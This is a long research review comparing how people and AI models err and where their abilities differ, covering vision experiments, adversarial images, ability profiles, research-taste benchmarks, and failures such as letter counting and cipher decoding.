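People and networks both name ordinary photographs so reliably that few mistakes are left to compare. When Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency in 2020, they therefore used harder pictures, including line drawings, black silhouettes and objects with the surface texture of something else. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or car. The short exposure follows Firestone's rule of putting machine limits on people, since most of these networks process a picture in a single pass. On the pictures with the wrong texture, kappa, the chance-corrected measure of shared right and wrong answers, came out as follows:

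| Pair | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet (2012) | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

CORnet-S was then the leading model of how the primate brain recognises objects, but its mistakes were almost the same as those of ResNet-50, a standard network. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet made mistakes more like people's on silhouettes, but not on these pictures or on line drawings. On ordinary photographs, the more accurate networks' mistakes were less like people's, but that comparison involved only two people and very few mistakes.

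Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 90 people, 52 networks and 17 sets of distorted images. Some of the newer networks had learned from hundreds of times more images. One of them, OpenAI's CLIP, had learned to match images with their accompanying text from the web.

| Network | Training images | Accuracy on distorted pictures | Kappa with people |
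|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| BiT-M (ResNet-101x1) | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
| CLIP | 400 million, with text | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

ResNet-50 scored 0.208 here and 0.068 in the earlier test because the pictures were different, so the gain from more data and text is the rise from 0.208 to 0.281. Agreement between people was still considerably higher. Noisy Student was much more accurate than people, which limits how high its kappa can be, but this explains little of its low score. A person who is right 70% of the time and a network that is right 83% of the time could still reach a kappa of about 0.65.

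The averages combine two different patterns. On five of the 17 sets, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred pictures, people were more accurate than the networks, and the more accurate networks made more human-like mistakes. On sketches, some networks trained on large datasets agreed with people more than with standard networks. On the other twelve sets, the best networks were more accurate than people, and the more accurate networks' mistakes were no more human-like than those of the other networks.

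Follow-up experiments left it unclear whether CLIP makes human-like mistakes because it learned from human-written text. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method did poorly on most distorted pictures, so the text seems to have helped only in combination with CLIP's transformer design. Geirhos and colleagues also had CLIP relabel all of ImageNet and trained a new ResNet-50 on its answers. The new network's mistakes were no more human-like than those of a ResNet-50 trained on the original labels, even when it learned from CLIP's probabilities for all 1,000 categories.

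A more recent test, *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), used distortions that are unlikely to appear anywhere on the web. It covered objects with stickers or geometric shapes, rebuilt pictures from bent vertical lines, and replaced small tiles with other photographs of a similar colour. The 19 participants had 2.5 seconds per picture, so they weren't limited to a fifth-of-a-second glimpse. The best of 58 networks far outperformed the best person on stickers and geometric shapes, while people did better than every network on the strongest vertical-line distortion. Kappa between networks and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older networks, so the mistakes had not become more human even though recognition had improved a great deal.

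### Texture and shape

Networks and people may fail on different pictures partly because they rely on different cues. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) created pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22% of ResNet-50's.

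ImageNet's labels do little to make a network prefer shape. One network that used only squares of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, still had the right label among its five best guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 93% for ResNet-50. The researchers then repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept its label, so that texture no longer indicated the label. The small-square network's score dropped to 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time.

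The labels and the network's design were the same in both cases, so the pictures determined which cue the network learned to use. The pictures also affected its mistakes. In the 2021 experiments on line drawings, kappa was 0.68 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, a different design trained on the same photographs, but only 0.10 between ResNet-50 and a second ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks resemble each other because they learn the same shortcuts from the same data. This doesn't explain every case, since the two ResNet-50s' mistakes on silhouettes were nearly as similar as those of ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

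*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cat-and-elephant test exaggerated the difference between people and networks. The test spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave networks more texture than shape. People answered by clicking outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept 76% after the shuffling. Networks with newer training methods kept 62% to 65%, and those trained on pictures with text came closest to people.

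The researchers' measurements show that the smoothing removed only about half of the fine texture, so the 80% doesn't show that ResNet-50 doesn't need it. The two groups also distinguish texture from shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a surface covered with small bottles as texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. Under either definition, standard networks depend more than people do on small-scale detail, and better training reduces the difference.

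Multimodal models, which handle both pictures and text, still seem to have trouble with shape. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that these models recognised the shapes of familiar objects much better than abstract shapes, while people were nearly perfect on both. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine small cues into a whole. On the same 60 pictures, GPT-5.5 recognised 18%, Qwen3.7-Plus 30% and people 67%, though the human figure is rough because only two people took that version. Results also varied by kind of picture. The best model beat the human average on one kind by 88% to 71%, and people beat it on another by 89% to 18%.

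These differences in accuracy and in which tasks are hard don't show whether multimodal models make human mistakes when they fail. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) finds that, when describing scenes, multimodal models rarely leave out relevant objects they have recognised, while older models did so more often. They still misidentify things. In one example, a Gemini model mistook a lamp for a second gun.

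### Adversarial images

An *adversarial image* is a picture that someone has altered very slightly to change how a network classifies it. The attacker calculates whether slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would make a chosen wrong category more probable, then shifts all the pixels accordingly. The photograph usually looks the same to a person, but the network may now classify a dog as a cat with high confidence. An alteration designed for one network often causes errors in others too.

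Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the alterations exploit patterns that really do predict the label but that people don't notice, rather than just showing that networks are fragile. To test this, they altered pictures so that a network mistook them for another category, then labelled them with that category. For example, a dog altered to be mistaken for a cat was labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone. Nearly all the labels would look wrong to a person, yet the new network recognised unaltered cats far more often than chance. The alterations must have carried some real information about what cats look like in photographs. When a network is trained only to predict labels, nothing in the training stops it from using such information, whether or not people can use it.

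People are also somewhat susceptible to these alterations. Elsayed and colleagues showed in 2018 that people who saw altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second made more mistakes in the direction the attacker intended. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time pressure, showing people two altered versions of the same picture and asking, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance, even when the picture didn't show a cat. So people and networks share some sensitivity to these patterns, but the effect is far larger in networks. People had to choose one of the two pictures, so even a very faint leaning could affect their answers, whereas a network may change its answer completely.

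If networks use patterns that people ignore, making those patterns useless should make networks more like people. *Adversarial training* attempts this by attacking the network throughout training and rewarding it for still answering correctly. Among the networks tested in 2021, those with stronger adversarial training had a stronger preference for shape. Kappa with people rose from 0.178 without adversarial training to 0.240 at the strongest setting, although accuracy on distorted pictures fell from 54.5% to 50.1%. These networks also became very sensitive to some large changes that people handle easily. For example, turning a picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

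### Where people and networks look for evidence

Two observers can give the same answer for different reasons. One might recognise a boat from its hull, and another from the water around it. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared the parts of ImageNet pictures that people considered important with the parts that mattered to 84 networks. All the pictures came from ImageNet's validation set, which is kept apart from the training set. The human data came from a game in which players revealed parts of a picture so that a partner could recognise it. For the networks, the researchers calculated how strongly each pixel affected the answer. They then correlated the human and network importance maps and divided the result by the agreement among people, so a score of 100% would mean that a network agreed with people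 as well as people agreed with each other.

People mostly chose animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel. Networks used the background more. The best score was only 38%, and more accurate networks generally scored lower. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, scored 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. About half of the networks scored no higher than a single average map that mostly marked the centre of the picture.

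The same decline appeared in a smaller version of the game where both players were people, and when people and networks had to spot animals in partly hidden pictures. These were useful checks, because the partner in the larger version was a network and players may have learned to reveal what helped a machine. Fel and colleagues don't conclude that the more accurate networks see better in every sense, because some of their gains in accuracy may come from shortcuts or faulty labels in ImageNet.

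Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found the same decline in hundreds of newer networks. They also found that as networks' accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, the networks became better at predicting the activity of neurons recorded in monkeys' brains, but above that accuracy they became worse at it.

The decline isn't inevitable. Fel and colleagues changed the quantity that training makes small to

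classification error + λ · (sum over scales i of the distance between N_i and H_i) + a penalty on large weights

where N_i is the network's map of important regions, H_i is the human map, i runs from fine to coarse versions of the maps, and λ sets how much the maps count. For a vision transformer, the likeness score rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and accuracy rose by 4%. The network also became more human-like at spotting animals in partly hidden pictures, which nobody had trained it to do. Linsley and colleagues report that networks trained this way respond to adversarial attacks in a more human way too.

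The players' clicks record what people think is important, which isn't quite the same as where they look. Eye movements might add different information, since people look at similar places when they search for an object, but someone can look at part of a picture without using it to decide. We therefore can't use the gains from clicks to predict how much training on gaze would help.

### What similarity judgments add to labels

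Standard training on labels treats all wrong answers as equally wrong. If a network gives "poodle" a probability of 60% for a picture of a poodle, its score is the same whether it gives the other 40% to "golden retriever" or to "truck". The score doesn't reflect the fact that poodles and golden retrievers are both dogs, although the network may learn some of this because dogs look alike.

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) measures what networks miss by comparing which of three pictures people and networks choose as the odd one out. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat. Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that this is because the models rely more on texture and background colour.

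When two of the three pictures showed the same category, networks trained on labels agreed with people about as well as people's own consistency allowed. When all three came from broadly different categories, a standard vision transformer agreed with people's most common choice 36% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. So it had learned from the labels to tell categories apart, but had learned hardly anything about which categories belong together.

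An earlier dataset held millions of human odd-one-out choices, but they covered only a few thousand pictures. Networks trained directly on these choices would memorise the pictures and lose other skills. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore adjusted one large network to predict the choices, much as a reward model learns to predict ratings. They then used it to judge which picture was the odd one out in sets of three from ImageNet, and trained the other networks on its judgments.

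The vision transformer's agreement with people on broadly different categories rose from 36% to 66%. This is higher than the 62% agreement among people because the target was the majority's choice, and individuals often choose differently. The networks also became less certain on questions that people took longer to answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, which had learned from a great deal of human text, did about as well as the better networks did before this training, and clearly worse than the networks did after it.

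Learning the human judgments also made the networks more accurate in 32 of 40 comparisons when they had only one labelled example of each category. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong and people find easier. Here the networks learned something people are good at, which removed mistakes that people would be less likely to make. These tests measured accuracy and agreement about similarity, and a network could improve on both without its remaining mistakes becoming the ones people make.

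## Relative strengths across abilities

Psychologists have known for more than a century that people's abilities are correlated. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test will probably be better than average at arithmetic, and scores on similar tests, such as two memory tests, are usually more closely related. If learning from people gave models a human-shaped profile, their abilities might be correlated in the same way, and they might also be strongest where people are strongest. Either could be true without the other, because two abilities can rise and fall together from model to model while models remain much better at one of them.

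### How factor analysis works

*Factor analysis* looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain the correlations between many tests. After rescaling every test to the same average and spread, it assumes that

score of person i on test j = λ_j1 · F_i1 + λ_j2 · F_i2 + … + e_ij

Here F_i1 is the person's level on factor 1, λ_j1 (the *loading*) is how much test j depends on that factor, and e_ij is everything specific to that test, including luck.

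If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. If vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 and arithmetic 0.6, their correlation should be 0.48. A reading test with a loading of 0.8 should correlate 0.64 with vocabulary. If the measured correlation is 0.80, reading and vocabulary must share something else, so the analysis adds a verbal factor. Analyses of human test scores typically produce one general factor that affects nearly every test, plus narrower ones for groups such as verbal, spatial and memory tests.

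### General ability or model size

Early applications to language models found something similar. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, labelled reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests. Models that scored higher on one test tended to score higher on the others, which gave a general factor. The study also found a narrower factor that combined knowledge with reading and writing.

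Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that such factors are often just proxies for model size. If scores on two tasks each correlate at 0.8 with size, they will correlate at 0.64 with each other even if nothing else connects them. In the same way, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children of mixed ages because both increase with age.

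Kearns proposes a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences its capabilities, and its capabilities influence its test scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, this statistical model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor that had looked like size disappeared. It was also better than a method that ignores measurement error at predicting scores on tests left out of the fitting.

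A factor that tracks model size could still be a real general ability, since larger models may be better at almost everything. But people don't differ from one another the way a model with one billion parameters differs from one with a hundred billion, so a general factor in models isn't good evidence that they got the organisation of their abilities from people.

### Do the abilities fall into human groups?

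Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *CogBattery*. They gave text versions of 13 psychology experiments to 54 open models with between 0.36 and 141 billion parameters. The experiments tested working memory, cognitive control, memory for events, social reasoning, and judging one's own answers.

A single dimension accounted for 39% of the variation in the models' scores and had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. When the researchers removed the effect of size from every task, the share fell to 27%, so size explains much but not all of what the tasks have in common.

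The measure of grouping was the average correlation between tasks from the same area minus the average correlation between tasks from different areas. A positive result means that tasks from the same area correlate more strongly. No group of people had taken all 13 tasks, but 345 people had taken five of them, covering working memory and cognitive control.

The result was 0.158 for people and −0.022 for models. The 95% interval for the difference of 0.180 runs from −0.102 to 0.371, so the models may lack the human grouping or may have it just as strongly. In a second group of 409 people who took three of the tasks, the conclusion depended on how the researchers scored a test of false memories.

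They also predicted how each model family would do on a task, using patterns from the other families. Adding the models' scores on tasks from the same area reduced the prediction error by 3%, with an interval from −5.9% to 6.0%. About 15% of all possible random groupings of the tasks helped as much or more. In 97 out of 100 simulations with grouping as strong as people's, 5% or fewer of the random groupings did as well. This is some evidence that grouping is weaker in models than in people, but it covers only these 13 tasks in text form, and the abilities could exist without showing up as groups.

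### Uneven scores on the same tasks

The levels differed much more clearly than the grouping did. These are some of the averages:

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating nine digits in order | 32.7% right | 75.0% right |
| Repeating three digits backwards | 96.1% right | 61.1% right |
| Saying that a letter matches the one two steps back when it doesn't (ordinary letters) | 7.1% of cases | 32.8% of cases |
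| Naming a colour while ignoring a conflicting word | 92.5% right | 55.5% right |
| Working out where someone with a false belief will look | 98.3% right | 77.2% right |

A model can easily repeat a long list that is still in its input, so the first row provides little evidence about memory. The second row is more surprising, because those digits were also in the input. Earlier work that Hou and colleagues cite suggests that some failures on the letter task may come from misunderstanding the instructions.

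No people took the text versions, and the researchers had to remove the experiments' time limits and real delays. Fifty-one of the 54 models answered without reasoning first, and the researchers tested no closed models.

The nine largest models without built-in reasoning, all with at least 27 billion parameters, came close to people on some tasks but not on others. A conflicting word raised their error rate by about 4 percentage points more than it raised people's, a difference that could be due to chance. On the letter task, their false-alarm rate was 35 percentage points higher than people's. Across all the tasks, larger models were not consistently closer to people.

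Models' stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones less well than people's confidence did, scoring 0.57 against 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing. For the 41 models whose answer probabilities were available, those probabilities scored 0.76. This means many models had information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence didn't reflect.

### A profile of eight capabilities

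Most questions need several abilities at once, so a low score doesn't show which of them is missing. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these abilities. They took about 19,500 questions from existing tests and had two language models rate, from 0 to 5, how much each question required each of 18 capabilities. They dropped two capabilities on which the models disagreed and merged the other 16 into eight, because many were nearly always needed together.

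They then estimated a level c for each capability from the questions a system got right and wrong. If a question demands level d of a capability, the system's margin is m = c − d. The chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where

z = α − log(average of e^(−m) over the capabilities the question needs)

and α is a constant shared by all the systems. The formula gives most weight to the weakest ability. If α is zero and a question needs two capabilities, one with a margin of 3 and the other with a margin of −1, the chance of success is 42%. Simply averaging the margins would give 73%.

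The averages for six systems from Google and OpenAI were:

| Capability | Estimated level | Accuracy on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts and meanings) | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Integrating and controlling information | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Episodic memory (events) | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 57.3% |
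| Instrumental reasoning (using objects for a purpose) | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Object permanence (keeping track of things out of sight) | 0.29 | 45.8% |

The profile had much the same shape in all six systems and seems far from human. Infants learn to keep track of hidden objects, while no person knows as many facts as a large language model.

But the estimates depend heavily on the method. The estimated levels were 1.99 for planning and 5.59 for semantic memory, although accuracy differed by less than two points between them. Nearly every question needed both, so the gap comes from the ratings and the formula as well as from the answers. The three weakest capabilities were also the hardest to tell apart from the others.

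Comparing one capability with another is also difficult because Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 4 in planning is as demanding as level 4 in social cognition. They intended level 1 on each scale to be within reach of most adults and level 5 within reach of only a few. If the scales achieved this, the typical adult would have a fairly flat profile and the models' profile would be clearly non-human. Nobody has checked this by giving the questions to people.

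The weakness in planning may also be going away. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six, scored 4.25 on planning, while the next best system scored 2.37. Newer models have gone further on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the player must discover by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this model matched and surpassed people's efficiency. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had expected models to need more actions than people even once they could solve it. ARC-AGI-3 tests planning together with exploration and learning, so it doesn't correspond exactly to the planning score above. It also doesn't show whether newer models still do badly on object permanence.

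### Strength where answers can be checked

Models may be strongest at tasks whose answers a program can check, whether or not people are good at them. Training on verifiable rewards, where an automatic check replaces human judgment, should have this effect.

Mathematics fits this idea best. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the models had the proof on October 18, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed the next day. In May, an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified that proof.

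Models have solved problems that the best human mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so their abilities are not generally limited to the human level. They also do well on collections of hard problems with known answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions.

Judging research proposals looks like the opposite case. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Four researchers from a group of ten scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least 2 points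 apart.

The best model, Fable 5, agreed with that researcher 60% of the time. People would agree an estimated 77% of the time, based on other researchers' scores. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

With 92 pairs, a model that guesses would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The gap to people is about two and a half standard errors if we treat the pairs as independent, but they aren't fully independent because they involve only 50 proposals. The gap is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

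The human figure of 77% applies to pairs about which at least one researcher felt sure. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs. People also find this task hard, so a model that does badly at it isn't departing from the human order of difficulty.

*TASTE* also has no right answer independent of the researcher's preference. A model loses the point if it prefers a proposal that would have produced better research but the researcher preferred the other one. In mathematics, a proof's correctness doesn't depend on anyone's preference. *TASTE* therefore shows that models predict experts' preferences poorly, which may or may not mean that their judgment is poor.

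### Research with a measurable result

A better comparison would keep the field the same and change only whether there is an objective result. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, come fairly close to this. They also study judgment in AI research, but they score it by what happens in experiments. The model or person decides which experiments to run, and a fixed coding model carries them out on a single chip for up to 40 hours. They measured skill as

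compute multiplier = computing the expert needs / computing the model needs

to reach the same score. They recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and compared the models with the best attempt on each task.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it needed less than half as much computing as the experts. Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68, but its interval included 1. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that models may look better on these tasks than they would at research in general, because they designed the tasks to be easy to verify and to give quick feedback.

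Together, the two tests suggest that models are better at research decisions with a measurable result than at predicting expert opinion. However, the model in *TasteVal* learns from each experiment before choosing the next, while in *TASTE* it compares two proposals only once. The two tests also used mostly different models.

Other evidence from research points the same way but is weaker. *IdeaTaste* (2026) examines whether models anticipate the papers that human researchers later write. Experts judged model proposals that matched no later paper, without knowing their origin, to be less feasible than human papers that the models had failed to anticipate. This suggests that the models differ from researchers in more than taste. But the human papers had an advantage in feasibility because they described completed work.

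In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading researcher's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Neither study design nor the choice of question can be checked automatically the way a proof can, although textbooks give rules for study design. The models were also held to a standard far above that of an ordinary researcher.

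*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two that lead its general capabilities index. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. That is one writer's impression, supported by other users' complaints.

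Checkability can't be the whole explanation. Prunty and colleagues kept only questions they could score automatically, and the systems were still much weaker on some capabilities than on others. Counting objects in pictures is also easy to check, yet it was among the weakest tasks for the models Kelly and colleagues tested. Performance may depend on whether developers actually used automatic checks to train a model on a task, not just on whether such checks are possible. Language models were already strong in language and factual knowledge before training on verifiable rewards became common, and the text they learned from is the more obvious source of those strengths.

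### Data, scale and the form of the task

Mathematics and research proposals differ in how much reasoning is published, as well as in whether a program can check the answer. Textbooks and websites contain many worked solutions to mathematics problems, but researchers seldom publish their reasons for turning down a proposal. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so we can't tell from its scores which of these made it good at mathematics.

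One could separate the effects of human data and reliable checking by training two copies of the same model on the same problems with the same amount of computing, one on human solutions and the other on verifiable rewards. A newly invented game would be an even better test, because no human text about it would exist. Go comes close to such a test, since AlphaGo Zero became superhuman with a reliable check and no human games. But it could also play as many practice games as it needed, which few real tasks allow.

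The opposite experiment would train a model on thousands of expert judgments of proposals. If the model then matched people, the problem would have been a lack of examples, not the lack of an automatic check. Baig and colleagues tried a small version by putting examples in the prompt, which helped some models but not others. The models often relied on shortcuts, such as noticing which techniques a particular researcher liked.

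Scale is a less convincing explanation. If judging proposals only required a more capable model, the newer models in Wang's test should have improved at it, as they have in mathematics. Extra reasoning did raise Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but the test had so few pairs that some of this gain may be noise. A more informative test would compare a series of models that differ only in size on both kinds of task.

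The form of the task clearly matters. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. In mathematics, a system can make many attempts and keep the one that passes the check, so the result may reflect the search as much as the model's judgment.

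The most useful test would be to carry out the proposals and compare both the models' and the experts' choices with the results. If models predicted the results as well as experts did, their low scores on *TASTE* would mostly reflect unfamiliarity with these researchers' preferences. If they did worse, the weakness would be in their judgment of research. Such a test would be expensive, because the human proposals that *TASTE* started from each describe about four months of work for one or two people, with up to $15,000 of computing a month.

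## Failures that people would not make, and their causes

Users usually see a model's individual answers, not its average scores, and some of those answers are wrong in ways that no competent person would be. A model that writes a working program may miscount the letters in a short word. *Jaggedness* is the common name for this mix of strength on some tasks and weakness on others that people find similar or easier. The known cases have several causes, and some of the gaps are closing much faster than others.

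### Letters hidden in word pieces

A program called a tokenizer splits text into pieces called tokens and gives a language model a number for each. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". A person can count the r's by looking at them, but to count them the model must have learned which letters each token contains.

Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words. GPT-4o did best but still got 17% of the words wrong, and most of the models got more than half wrong. Errors correlated more strongly with the number of repeated letters in a word (0.45 to 0.72) than with the number of pieces the model split it into (0.14 to 0.30), so word pieces explain little of the pattern, though they are the obvious explanation. The models could usually tell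 which letters a word contained, but often miscounted letters that occurred more than once.

Uzan and Pinter's *CharBench* (2025), a much larger test, also found that the number of pieces a word was split into hardly affected how well models counted a letter. The pieces mattered more when models had to give a letter's position in the word. GPT-4o was less accurate when the letter was in a longer piece, with a correlation of about −0.25 between piece length and accuracy.

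The models could also spell. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 spell 1,000 single-token words, and both got more than 99% right. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studied open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which scored close to chance at counting letters when they had to answer immediately. The researchers could often read the correct count from the models' internal activity, but the last few layers lowered its probability in favour of a wrong one.

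These results don't rule out word pieces as a cause of counting errors. The correlations compare words cut in different ways, and every model tested read pieces of some kind, so we can't tell how well a model that read single letters would count.

But models also lose count when nothing is hidden from them. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models rows of identical items, such as the letter a repeated with commas in between, and looked for the length at which each model stopped usually giving the exact count. Whenever the test gave a clear result, the model eventually lost count, typically at about 50 items and always by 627. Claude Fable 5 was right at nearly every length up to 317, then lost count within a narrow range of lengths.

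For 77 models that can run with reasoning on or off, turning it on produced a median change of zero in results, although the typical model used 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan suggest that written notes help only if the model can tie them to a place in the text. In a row of identical items, a note reading "40 so far" doesn't show where the 41st item is. A person would mark the place with a pencil. The comparison with people depends on allowing the pencil, since someone counting 300 letters by eye would probably lose their place too. In 32 of its 47 mistakes beyond its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short, an error that a person counting aloud could also make.

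Length also causes failures on other tasks. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models, including o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks that are easy but tedious for people. The models failed every kind of task once the researchers made it large enough.

Everyday products still miscount letters. *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, June 2026) reported that Google's AI Overview kept finding P's in "Google". *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, September 2026) described a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode miscounted the e's in "seventeen" as three, even after spelling the word correctly. An OpenAI employee explained that voice mode was running an older model, which can pass questions to a stronger one but hadn't done so here. Neither report shows that the strongest models still miscount letters when they answer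 directly.

### Probable text instead of correct text

Another group of failures comes from what pretraining rewards. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A person who can decode one such message can decode any other, because the steps are the same. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

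GPT-4 also did better when the cipher was a common one. People online often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, but seldom use a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but decoded the same message with a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

The researchers had predicted this from the training objective. By Bayes' rule,

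P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) · P(answer)

The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second is how common the answer is as text. Only one answer fits a cipher, so the second factor should make no difference. But if the model's decoding is slightly uncertain, the second factor can determine the answer. Suppose a sentence ends "a bridge of their owl", and the model's decoding favors "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1. If "own" is 1,000 times more likely than "owl" in that place, the two factors together favor "own" by 50 to 1. Models needn't calculate the factors separately for this to happen, because the formula describes the problem they are trained to solve rather than the steps they take.

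The follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Model and task | What varied | Accuracy, common case | Accuracy, rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, decoding a shift cipher | How probable the answer is as text | 51% | 13% |
| GPT-4, reversing a list of words | How probable the answer is as text | 97% | 53% |
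| GPT-4, encoding a shift cipher | How probable the original sentence is | 21% | 11% |
| GPT-4, translating into Pig Latin | How common the version of the word game is | 42% | 23% |
| o1-preview, decoding a shift cipher | How probable the answer is as text | 92% | 47% |

The o1-preview model was far more accurate, but its performance still depended on how probable the answer was. At first, the task's frequency seemed to make no difference, because the model got nearly everything right. But on a harder sorting test that used only words beginning with i, it did worse at reverse alphabetical order than at alphabetical order. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although its accuracy on the two tasks was 100% and 99.9%.

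Models have improved a great deal in the two years since, and the best may now solve all these tasks. That alone wouldn't show that the effect is gone, because a model might still need more work to reach the improbable answer, as with the acronyms.

Training on human text can produce a pattern of errors that isn't human. For example, GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly, but it also answered 30 when there were 29. People find 29 letters no harder to count than 30, but they write "30" more often. So the difficulty of something for a model can depend on how often people have written it instead of how hard they find it.

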